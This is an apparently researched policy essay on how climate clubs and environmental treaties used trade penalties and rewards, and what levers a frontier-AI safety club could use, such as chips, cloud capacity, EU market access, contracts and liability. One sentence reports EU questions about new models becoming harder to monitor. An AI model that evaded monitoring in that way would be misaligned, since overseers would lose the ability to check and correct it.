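Iverson addresses the problem of small clubs by demanding less from outsiders. The United States and the European Union form a first tier and choose a carbon price together. All other countries must charge at least 43 percent of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. Iverson sets this fraction as high as possible without provoking a trade war, so the result depends on his assumptions about when other countries would retaliate.

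In his model, countries acting alone cut emissions by 7 percent of the efficient amount. An ordinary club of the United States and the European Union that attracted nobody else would raise that to 9 percent. The tiered club reaches 32 percent. One reason is that other countries have cheap ways to cut emissions that a small club leaves unused. The other is that when the first tier raises its own price by $10, the rest of the world has to raise its price by $4.30, so the first tier gets more for its effort. It therefore chooses a price at 60 percent of the efficient level, compared with 11 percent when the United States and the European Union act alone. If the two didn't cooperate on their price, perhaps because neither could punish the other, the tiered club would still achieve 16 percent.

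In AI, this approach would make the leading developers' home state a founder of the club instead of its target. The United States might accept stricter rules for its own developers if each rule obliged developers elsewhere to adopt a weaker version. But the leading companies would then carry a heavier burden than those trying to catch up. A country with a higher carbon price than others may lose some of its industry, but stricter AI rules could make US developers lose their lead, and the United States might not agree to that.

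### Rewards and conditional promises

Members could also reward joining instead of penalizing staying out. *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) tests this in a simulation of 140 countries and the European Union. Each member must spend at least 1 percent of its GDP on cutting emissions. In return, it gets preferential trade with the other members, which is worth more as the club grows. One or more enthusiastic countries start the club and stay as long as they are better off than they would be without it. Every other country joins only if its own gains exceed the cost.

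Members can also promise to cut their emissions further if another country joins. Suppose joining would cost India 100 and bring it benefits of 70. The existing members would gain 60 from India's cuts, so they offer further cuts of their own that cost them 40 and are worth 35 to India. India then gains 5 by joining, and the others gain 20.

The table shows the share of the world's emissions the club ends up covering. In a club of only the United States and the European Union, the small reward would add about 0.3 percent to each member's GDP, roughly the gain projected in one study of a transatlantic trade deal. The medium reward would add 0.6 percent and the large one 0.75 percent.

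| Founders | Conditional promises | No reward | Small reward | Medium reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | 0% | 41% | 47% | 100% |
| United States | Yes | 0% | 47% | 77% | 100% |
| European Union | No | 0% | 36% | 61% | 100% |
| European Union | Yes | 0% | 50% | 79% | 100% |
| Both | No | 0% | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Both | Yes | 50% | 56% | 79% | 100% |
| China | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
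| China | Yes | 0% | 0% | 76% | 100% |

Even the small reward lets the United States or the European Union bring in China, which has much to lose from its own emissions. With the medium reward, promises raise the coverage of an American-founded club from 47 to 77 percent. Without a reward, promises achieve very little unless the United States and the European Union start the club together. On these figures, a climate club could grow large without imposing new tariffs.

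The reward is closer to Nordhaus's tariff than it looks, since in both cases an exporter outside the club pays more at the border than a competitor inside. But under the reward, outsiders keep their existing access and so have less reason to retaliate, which is an advantage while the club is small.

Hovi and colleagues say their results show a club's prospects under relatively favourable conditions. They assume that everyone believes the promises, that members follow the rules, and that polluting industries don't move outside the club. When they halved the assumed damage from climate change, countries cooperated little unless the reward was large. The model also requires founders willing to spend 1 percent of GDP before anyone has followed them.

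The hardest part of creating a safety club would be finding a reward for joining. The leading developers already sell in most rich countries, so the members would have to offer something new, such as large government contracts. If members could offer only continued access to their markets, the developers and the US government would see the offer as a threat. Conditional promises look more useful, because a leading developer that fears careless rivals would benefit if those rivals agreed to stricter testing once it joined.

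### The Climate Club and the EU's border charge

In 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz used Germany's G7 presidency to push for an international climate club. The Climate Club opened in December 2023, at the UN climate summit in Dubai, with 36 members. They work on standards for low-carbon steel and cement and help poorer countries find support for cleaner industry. They don't have to adopt a carbon price, and they charge outsiders no tariff. In Nordhaus's model no country joins a club without a tariff, but members of his club have to raise their carbon prices. Joining the Climate Club requires very little of a government, so the number of members is almost no evidence that they cut emissions more than they would have anyway.

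Earlier clubs without penalties have a poor record. Hovi and colleagues cite a review of 17 climate clubs that found them to be little more than forums for political dialogue. In 2015 the members of Mission Innovation, a club of large economies that share information about clean energy research, promised to double their public spending on such research within five years. Myslikova and Gallagher calculated that the spending rose by 38 percent.

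The European Union charges importers of carbon-intensive goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser for the emissions from making them, although it has not formed a climate club. The charge is meant to make foreign producers face the same carbon price as European ones. It has applied since January 2026 and will rise in stages until 2034.

By itself, such a charge does little for the climate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that even if every country used the border taxes that suited it best, world emissions would fall by only another 1.3 percent. More than 80 percent of the emissions from production come from industries that trade little, so border taxes hardly affect them. The taxes also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which makes the fuels cheaper for countries without a carbon price. Devarajan and colleagues expect the EU's charge to have little effect on world emissions because exporters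 can sell their goods elsewhere.

Those estimates leave out any government that adopts a carbon price in response. The EU deducts from its charge any carbon price a producer has paid at home, so a country that taxes its own steelmakers keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey, which sends about 40 percent of its exports to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up an emissions trading system. China extended its own system to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Both countries began preparing these steps before the EU adopted the charge, so the timing doesn't prove that the charge caused them, though it probably led Turkey to act sooner.

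The United States has not adopted a national carbon price. In August 2025, as part of a trade deal, it got the European Commission to promise more flexibility in how the EU's carbon border charge applies. The United States was large enough to bargain over the charge, while Turkey, which depends on European customers, changed its law.

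## What happened when environmental treaties restricted trade with outsiders

In the models, tariffs worked because outsiders joined to avoid the losses. Governments have tried something similar in real treaties, but mostly by banning trade in particular goods rather than taxing everything an outsider sells. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note written for the negotiations on a plastics treaty, gives two purposes for such rules: to give countries a reason to join, and to stop outsiders from benefiting from other countries' efforts without making any of their own.

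The treaties on ozone, hazardous waste and endangered species now include nearly every country, yet their rules on trade with outsiders range from strict to very mild. Near-universal membership is therefore poor evidence that a trade rule worked. A better test is whether the countries that needed a treaty least joined it because of its trade rule.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and in the 1980s companies used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam and clean electronics. But they rise into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding life on earth from ultraviolet light. A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country that kept using them could still benefit from other countries' restraint. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries promised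 to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1998. They later agreed to end production and consumption almost completely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years.

The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from outsiders within a year of the treaty's entry into force. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the rule expanded. From 1993, members also couldn't export the main CFCs to outsiders. By May of that year, they had to stop importing outsiders' refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and fire extinguishers that contained the chemicals. The members' technical experts advised in 1993 against extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, because detecting any tiny traces left would have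 cost far more than it was worth and was sometimes impossible.

The treaty also gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. It limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 countries could no longer subtract exports to outsiders. A country that made 100 tons and sold 30 to an outsider would have been counted as consuming 70 tons under the old rule and 100 under the new one, which might have put it over its limit.

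An outsider could escape the ban by showing that it met the treaty's limits. This exemption did little to weaken the treaty, because an outsider that used it had already borne the cost of complying.

### The United States and DuPont

The United States was never an outsider, although it seemed to have the most to lose. In 1987 its industries used a third of the world's CFCs, its companies sold more than $500 million of them a year, and more than $128 billion of installed equipment relied on them. But it had already banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978. In the talks that began in 1981, it proposed international controls that would start with aerosols, which would have required little further change in the United States. The European Community preferred to limit production capacity.

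Americans also stood to gain a great deal from the treaty. Slaper and colleagues, whose estimates the OECD reports, estimated that skin cancer would quadruple by 2100 if countries did nothing. They estimated that the Protocol, as strengthened by 1992, would prevent about 6,500 cases per million Americans in 2100. The rate at the time of the study was about 2,000 per million. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which helped the public grasp the danger much more easily.

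DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Few customers would pay more for a substitute while they could buy cheap CFCs, so a treaty limiting CFCs would create the market for substitutes. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, suggest that once this market was large, DuPont and other producers may have stood to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. They would then have preferred a treaty that every country joined. Patents would strengthen that preference, because a company can charge more for a chemical that only it may make.

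People still disagree about whether the treaty led to the substitutes or the reverse. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the agreement set off a huge research effort. Others think industry supported the cuts because it had already made a breakthrough on substitutes. DuPont's announcement suggests something in between, since the company expected to have substitutes but wanted a reason to produce them in volume. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had a promising safety technique that customers wouldn't pay for until a rule required it.

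Replacing CFCs also cost less than industry had predicted. In 1989 DuPont expected non-fluorocarbon alternatives to replace 32 percent of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it expected 49 percent. Texas Instruments changed how it made electronics and saved more than $300,000 a year on cleaning. According to Dugoua (2021), CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

For producers inside the treaty, the trade ban was mainly protection. Without it, a company that cut its output could have lost sales to a new factory in a country that hadn't joined. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* reports that the first 46 countries to ratify included all the major producers, so the largest suppliers were already inside the treaty when the ban began.

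### South Korea, India and China

South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, is probably the best example of a country that did so because of the trade rules. Its CFC output rose from 36 percent of national consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of switching away from CFCs well above the aid it could expect. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers.

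The threat to those exports was weaker than it looked. Electronics factories used CFCs largely as a cleaning solvent, which left no detectable trace in many finished goods, and the year after South Korea joined, the members gave up on banning such goods. A threat can evidently work before anyone knows whether it is practical. South Korea also had other reasons to join, including technical help, the ten-year delay, and clear signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning CFCs.

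In 1986, India used about 2,400 tons of ozone-depleting chemicals and China about 46,600, compared with about 364,000 in the United States (weighted by the damage each chemical does). But India and China had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, and most of their people didn't yet own a refrigerator. If the two countries stayed out of the treaty, their growing use could eventually cancel much of what its members had achieved. Both governments said they would join only if they got enough financial help.

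Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol before its members met in London in 1990 and agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of complying. The fund's budget for 1991 to 1993 was $160 million, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Both countries had held out for funding, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Membership among developing countries grew quickly after the London meeting.

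The money was modest by the industry's standards. American companies' annual CFC sales had been more than six times the extra $80 million, and the fund's budgets up to 1999 totaled only $1.29 billion. The World Bank's projects under the fund cost about $5,000 for each ton of CFCs or similar chemicals they were to eliminate. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position and didn't make full use of it.

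Joining the treaty didn't restrain India and China at first. Between 1986 and 1994, China's CFC consumption nearly doubled and India's almost tripled. The treaty allowed this because developing countries didn't have to freeze their consumption until 1999. *Who will win the ozone game?* considers this long delay a source of instability. A safety club that gave a leading developer ten years to comply might get the developer's signature but no safer models for most of that time.

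### Barrett's explanation and its rivals

Scott Barrett has argued that the Montreal Protocol's trade threat was decisive. Countries that stayed out would lose trade with members, and would lose more as other countries joined. Members also had a reason to enforce the ban, because it kept CFC production from moving to non-members. Once nearly every country had joined, there was almost nobody left to punish, so a successful threat would have left little evidence.

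The Protocol also avoided the weakness of small clubs. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Its members therefore already made up a large market when they restricted trade with outsiders.

A rival explanation is that the largest users would have cut CFCs anyway, because the benefits at home were large and the costs bearable. Murdoch and Sandler examined the early cuts in CFC emissions as voluntary provision of a public good. Kellenberg and Levinson (2013), in *Waste of Effort?*, count that work among the studies that found no significant effect of joining a treaty on pollution. The rival explanation fits the United States well, but Barrett's better explains why South Korea would give up a growing industry whose replacement looked expensive.

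Side payments are a better explanation than the trade threat for why India and China joined. For almost three years after 1987, hardly any developing countries joined under the trade threat alone. That isn't quite a fair test, because the first import ban began only in 1990 and the ban on products came later still. Until then, a country could wait without losing much. But India and China demanded payment and joined after the members had agreed to provide it. The OECD thinks the causes can't be separated cleanly. It considers the fund critical in bringing in India and China, and says the trade restrictions then made joining the best choice for practically every other country.

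In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) uses the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate whether, and how strongly, each ratification encouraged or discouraged others. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and membership becomes more attractive over time whatever the others do. Countries ratify sooner than they otherwise would if each new member also makes joining more attractive to the rest, and later if each new member makes free-riding more tempting. Wagner then uses simulations to explore what could have caused the effect he estimates.

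The simulations are needed because things other than a trade ban, such as cheaper substitutes or diplomatic pressure, could also speed up ratification. Beron and colleagues had earlier looked for signs that countries influenced one another's decisions to ratify the Protocol and found none. Ratification dates can therefore support Barrett's account only indirectly.

Amendments to the Protocol added new chemicals, and a member that hasn't ratified an amendment counts as an outsider for trade in the chemicals it covers. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London amendment and 72 the Copenhagen one. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman find that countries that liberalised trade with each other ratified amendments faster, and even faster when the trade deal included commitments to the Protocol. Such deals were also associated with better compliance. Governments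 that sign them may be more cooperative in the first place, but the finding suggests that countries can be rewarded with market access as well as threatened with losing it.

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), 197 states have ratified the Protocol and none has withdrawn, although the treaty lets members leave after four years.

### The Basel Convention

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste also restricts trade with outsiders, but it failed to bring in the United States. Governments adopted it in 1989 after a public outcry over companies dumping toxic waste from rich countries in Africa. A member may export hazardous waste only if the receiving country agrees and can show that it will handle the waste safely. Members may trade such waste with outsiders only under Article 11, which permits separate agreements with standards as environmentally sound as the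 Convention's.

The Convention now has about 190 members. The United States signed it in 1990, and the Senate consented to it in 1992, but Congress never passed the laws needed to carry it out. *LAWS666 — Unit 12 — Background and Issues*, a set of law course notes, explains that the United States trades waste for recycling with other rich countries under OECD rules, and has used agreements with Canada and Mexico to trade waste for disposal. It therefore keeps much of the trade it would have as a member, and Congress has had little reason to pass those laws.

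Article 11 of the Basel Convention resembles the Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders that comply, but it gives a large outsider more freedom to negotiate. Under the Montreal Protocol, all the members together had to determine that an outsider fully met the treaty's limits. The Basel Convention lets an outsider negotiate with just the few members it wants to trade with, and those members may want the trade as much as it does. If a safety club had a similar exception, the United States could stay out and make separate deals with the allies whose customers mattered most to American developers.

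The Convention seems to have done little to reduce the international waste trade, which grew from 45 million tons in 1992 to 221 million in 2008. Kellenberg and Levinson examined shipments in 60 categories of waste among 124 countries. In a simple comparison, shipments were 33 percent lower when the exporter was a member, but countries may have joined because their waste exports were growing slowly anyway. When Kellenberg and Levinson compared the same pairs of countries before and after both had joined, and allowed for everything else that changed in each country from year to year, they found no effect.

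A later amendment was meant to stop rich countries from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones. Kellenberg and Levinson found that rich countries that ratified it cut their exports no more than they otherwise would have. They also found no sign that traders had rerouted waste through rich countries outside the ban.

One of Kellenberg and Levinson's results does suggest that the rule on outsiders had an effect. They repeated the analysis with 20 categories that match the Convention's own list of hazardous wastes more closely, and found that shipments between two countries were 48 percent higher once both had joined, possibly because the rule had blocked trade while only one was a member. If so, some countries did lose trade by staying out, and joining allowed them to ship more hazardous waste.

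*Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements* (Deltas and Thakur, 2023) estimates how much waste trade a country would gain or lose by joining an environmental treaty, depending on how many other countries were already members.

| Share of countries in the Convention | Effect of joining on trade with an outsider | Effect on trade with a member | Overall effect on the joining country's waste trade |
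|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −62% | −23% | −42% |
| 60% | −63% | −2% | −26% |
| 70% | −62% | +30% | +2% |
| 80% | −59% | +83% | +54% |
| 90% | −52% | +182% | +159% |

Until about 70 percent of countries had joined, a new member lost more trade with outsiders than it gained with members. The rule therefore discouraged countries from joining early, and those that did must have had other reasons. Deltas and Thakur find that countries joined many other environmental treaties sooner. In their preliminary model of the decision to join, a larger gain in trade made a country more likely to join, so the rule probably helped bring in later members once enough countries had joined for other reasons.

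Even then, some countries took a long time to join. The UN Treaty Collection shows that Afghanistan signed in 1989 but ratified only in 2013, and that Angola joined in 2017. The table suggests that by then joining would have more than doubled a typical country's waste trade. Presumably that trade mattered too little to these governments for them to hurry.

### Endangered species

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) is milder still. Members may trade protected plants and animals only with permits. Under Article X, a member can accept comparable documents from an outsider's authorities, so an outsider that issues them can keep trading. But it avoids little work by staying out, because it still needs officials to check shipments and issue the documents.

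Article XIV lets individual members set stricter conditions for trade or ban it completely, as India pointed out in a paper to the World Trade Organization. A large importer could therefore refuse an outsider's documents, but the treaty doesn't require it to.

CITES barely penalises outsiders, yet it has about 185 members, almost as many as the Montreal Protocol. The OECD's *Trade Measures in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes CITES, the Montreal Protocol and the Basel Convention as universally subscribed and finds that their experience with trade measures varied. Given how many countries joined CITES, the Montreal Protocol's membership can't by itself show that its trade ban was decisive. A treaty with fairly light obligations can grow through diplomacy, aid and countries' wish to vote on its rules. Those motives would probably be weaker if membership meant delaying a country's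 most valuable new products.

### Fishing under flags of convenience

Regional fishing bodies set catch limits for tuna, swordfish and other fish on the high seas, but only their members have to enforce them. A ship answers mainly to the country whose flag it flies, so an owner who dislikes the limits can register it in a country that hasn't joined. These registrations are called flags of convenience. *Fishing under Flags of Convenience* (DeSombre, 2005) reports that efforts to persuade such countries to join had little success, and that the fishing bodies then began restricting access to their members' markets.

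In 1996 the commission for Atlantic tuna told its members to stop importing bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama. Panama joined the commission in 1998, Honduras in 2001 and Belize in 2005. DeSombre finds more generally that some flag states responded to trade measures by joining, and others took steps to stop their ships from fishing. Ships that still ignored the rules risked having nowhere to sell their catch.

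These countries had little reason to resist. They earned fees from registering foreign ships, but most of the profit from the fish went to others. The members included Japan, by far the largest buyer of bluefin, so the ban closed the main market. The episode is good evidence that a market ban can sway a small country with a minor interest in the trade, but much weaker evidence about a country whose leading industry is at stake.

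The problem continued even after the small countries joined. *Flags for Sale* tests 38 possible reasons foreign owners choose a particular flag and finds that the most attractive flags belong to countries that largely don't cooperate on managing fish stocks, whether or not they have ratified the main agreements. The campaign group EJF (2021) found flags of convenience still widespread 16 years after DeSombre's article. Some countries openly register any foreign ship for a fee, while others have company laws so lax that foreigners control much of their fleet.

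A company with large data centres and thousands of employees can't move to another country as easily as a ship owner can change flags by filling in forms. But a safety club that penalised the company's home state for staying out could still fail to constrain the company if that state joined and then did little to enforce the rules.

A rule can also apply to the ship itself. MARPOL, an international convention on pollution from ships, requires oil tankers to carry certain equipment. Narita and Wagner cite Barrett's observation that tanker owners gain more from installing it as more ports comply with the convention. An owner who wants to use those ports needs the equipment whatever flag the ship flies, so the rule depends less on the flag state's willingness to enforce it.

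### When a trade rule moves a strong outsider

| Outsider | What it stood to lose | Way around the rule | Result | Was the trade rule the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, ozone | Electronics exports to rich members | Only by meeting the limits | Joined in 1992 | Probably a large part of it |
| China and India, ozone | Supplies of CFCs and some exports | Only by meeting the limits | Joined in 1991 and 1992, after the fund | Not by itself |
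| United States, waste | Some waste trade | Separate agreements | Stayed out | It had little effect |
| Belize, Honduras and Panama, tuna | Sales of bluefin | Ships could change flag | Joined between 1998 and 2005 | Probably |

The trade rules most clearly influenced outsiders that sold members goods they couldn't easily sell elsewhere. South Korea's exporters needed American and European buyers, and the tuna fleets needed Japanese ones. China made its own CFCs and had an enormous home market, so the threat of trade restrictions alone was less persuasive. Size matters because a strong outsider is usually a large economy with customers of its own.

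A strong outsider is also more likely to get an exemption. The United States has separate waste agreements and won a promise of flexibility over the EU's carbon border charge, and India got nuclear fuel while keeping its weapons. The Montreal Protocol's members made exemptions depend on what an outsider did. That is safer than letting each member negotiate its own deal, because the members with the most to lose from a dispute would be the first to settle.

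Complying must also cost less than the penalty, at least after any help from other members. For ozone, the fund and falling prices for substitutes kept the cost low enough. If CFCs had been as hard to replace as coal was in the 1990s, the same ban might have produced a large group of countries that traded CFCs among themselves. A fund like the one for India and China would do little for a leading AI developer, whose losses from a delayed release could exceed the fund's entire budget for the 1990s, so members would get further by making the rules cheaper to follow.

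Support at home may be the hardest to replace. When the United States backed the ozone treaty, its public was alarmed, substitutes were expected soon, and DuPont had stopped resisting. Joining the hazardous waste treaty required Congress to pass a law, but few voters had heard of the treaty, and its trade rule didn't hurt the country enough to make Congress act.

None of these treaties has applied a strict trade ban to a very large country determined to stay out. Most of the big producers had joined the Montreal Protocol before its trade ban began, and the members of the Basel Convention kept a way to trade with the United States. These treaties therefore can't show whether a harsh enough penalty would bring in a country where joining lacks domestic support, which the founders of a safety club without the United States would need to know.

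## Which penalties a safety club could use against AI developers

The electronics makers that helped bring South Korea into the ozone treaty couldn't easily have replaced their American and European customers. A leading AI developer also has foreign customers, and it buys chips and rents data centres that it can't quickly replace. Members of a safety club could try to cut it off from these customers, chips or data centres, but most of them are controlled by American companies or depend on the US government's cooperation.

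### Chips and chip-making machines

The supply of advanced AI chips depends mainly on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's machines from the Netherlands. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, says that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making AI chips have one to three suppliers, while each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59.

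Every leading developer needs new chips. Google designs its own and so depends less on Nvidia, but it still needs TSMC to make them.

A developer that lost its supply of new chips could keep using the ones it had. If its rivals' computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace, a developer that started level with them would have 40 percent of their capacity after one year and 16 percent after two. The cutoff would work too slowly to stop a dangerous release next month, but it would frighten a company that wanted to stay at the frontier. It would frighten the five leaders less if the club cut them all off together, because none would fall behind the others.

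Such a ban would be very expensive for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, since American companies are among the chip industry's biggest customers. The United States could also retaliate. American companies supply the main software for designing chips, and ASML's factory in San Diego builds the light sources for the company's most advanced machines. By stopping these supplies, the United States could shut down much of the industry that the allies were trying to use against it.

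### What export controls did to Chinese developers

The United States has been denying chips to capable developers since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. It tightened the rules a year later, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chip-making machines.

The controls have kept Chinese companies short of computing power, but by Raschka's measure their best model is only about three months behind the frontier. They kept up partly by training more efficiently and partly by finding other sources of computing power. They bought weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, rented capacity abroad and sometimes used smuggled chips. American companies also accuse them of distilling American models.

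Nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be to the Americans without the controls, and they might even have been level or ahead. A three-month lag could also hurt an American leader badly, since its best margins come from its newest models. The Chinese record therefore suggests that losing access to chips wouldn't drive a strong developer out of the field but could make it lose the lead.

The record contains much less evidence about whether a developer would accept safety rules to avoid the penalty, because the United States never offered China chips in return for testing its models or delaying their release. A Chinese company could have been refused chips even if it had adopted the strictest safety rules.

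American policy also shows how hard it is to maintain a ban on chip sales. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. That summer it agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. A safety club's members would face similar pressure from their own chip companies.

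China retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. In *Pax Silica*, Stanciuc (2026) describes China's near-monopolies on critical minerals as a weapon in the tariff war. China is also trying to reproduce every stage of the chip supply chain, though the MIRI Technical Governance Team considers its progress slow. If China succeeds, a chip ban will have created a second supplier for anyone the club wants to exclude.

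### Data-centre capacity

A club that controlled the cloud providers could pressure OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware. Together, the two companies used almost half of the five leading developers' computing power at the end of 2025. Losing a provider would hurt them immediately, unlike losing the supply of new chips.

But the main providers are American companies with their own reasons to refuse, and only American law could force them to cut off a developer. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If they cut off the developers they invested in, they would lose revenue and damage their own investments.

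Other governments control the land, electricity and permits for data centres in their own countries. If a developer lost a tenth of its capacity because it was in member states, and its capacity elsewhere kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be back to its old level in about six weeks. The host countries would lose the investment for good, probably to a neighbour outside the club. The threat of losing capacity in member states would become more serious if electricity shortages in the United States pushed developers to build much more of their capacity abroad.

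### Access to the European market

Even without the United States, a club's members would control access to their own customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and clearer privacy information. One medium-sized country had changed a leading developer's conduct within a month, but the changes cost OpenAI little and did not alter its models.

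The European Union now has much broader powers under its AI Act, which covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that from August 2 the European Commission could evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It could also fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

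Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it in the summer of 2025 (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), as did OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

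Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories can also join a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, on how to apply the code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and they will benefit from greater trust. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the matters that chapter covers.

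These rewards are modest, and a company that turns them down, as Meta did, still has to obey the AI Act. Four of the five leading developers accepted the safety chapter, including SpaceXAI, which hadn't joined the Frontier Model Forum. The most likely reason is that the code offered them an easier way to meet obligations they already had. A safety club could therefore get a leading developer to sign by offering benefits like quicker paperwork, provided that a law with penalties applies to the developer whether or not it signs.

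Since August the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose what the law calls systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce it. Mätzler, who works for a firm that represents developers in the EU, says supervision was very cooperative before August.

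In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament called on EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Judging by the letter, the Commission hadn't yet used its stronger powers, so nobody knows whether they would make a leading developer comply.

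The Commission seems to expect long cases. It normally has five years to impose a fine, but under draft rules from October, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A developer may replace its best model several times before such a case ends.

### What a market ban would change

The EU's choice of penalty matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €40 billion a year, a fifth of them in Europe, and a 50% profit margin. A new safety rule would delay its next model by two months and cost it €2 billion.

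| What the developer does | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Delays the model everywhere | €2 billion |
| Ignores the rule and pays the largest possible fine | €1.2 billion |
| Ignores the rule and loses the European market for a year | €4 billion |
| Delays the model only in Europe | €0.4 billion |

The fine would cost the developer less than a worldwide delay, and losing the market would cost it more. But the developer would do best by delaying the model only in Europe. That would protect Europeans from some misuse of the model for two months, while the developer could keep selling it everywhere else and training its successor. Companies have already held products back from Europe. In 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next image-capable models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

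Rules about testing would spread further than rules about when a model can be released. A developer that has tested a model thoroughly enough to sell it in Europe has also tested the model Americans will use, and may as well fix any flaw for everyone. A club relying on market access would therefore do better to demand tests, reports and fixes than long delays. But it would have little power over a developer that used its most dangerous model only inside the company.

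A ban would also hurt the members, because their hospitals, banks and software companies would lose access to some of the best models while competitors abroad kept it. European customers can switch between several American suppliers, so excluding one of them would do the EU much less harm than excluding all five.

### Public contracts

Governments can refuse to buy from a developer without banning others from buying. The United States tried this against Anthropic in 2026 to get the company to loosen restrictions on its models.

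Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its Claude models on Pentagon work. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using the models.

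Anthropic didn't give in and challenged the government in two courts. In August a judge in California ruled that one of the two designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could go on removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

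The $200 million contract was small for a company of this size. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 come to about that much every day and a half. The designation could cost Anthropic more, since it also affected what military contractors could use. Still, Anthropic had staked its reputation on the limits it was defending, and another developer might have given them up. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

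A safety club would have a stronger legal position if it wrote its rules into tenders from the start, because it would be choosing what to buy instead of punishing an existing supplier. But most members' contracts would be smaller than the Pentagon's. They might be large enough to get a developer to accept an extra outside test, but probably not to delay a major release.

### Liability and insurance

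A club could also make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Legislatures and courts decide who is liable, and their authority usually extends to foreign companies that sell in their country. Revised EU rules due to apply from December 9, 2026 treat software as a product, so a consumer injured by a faulty AI system may be able to claim compensation without proving negligence.

Members could go further and admit only developers with insurance. Countries in the main convention on oil pollution must already refuse entry to large oil tankers without proof of insurance, whatever flag the ships fly. This gives insurers a reason to check the ships. Several of the world's largest reinsurers, which insure other insurers, are European, so a club without the United States would have some influence over who got cover.

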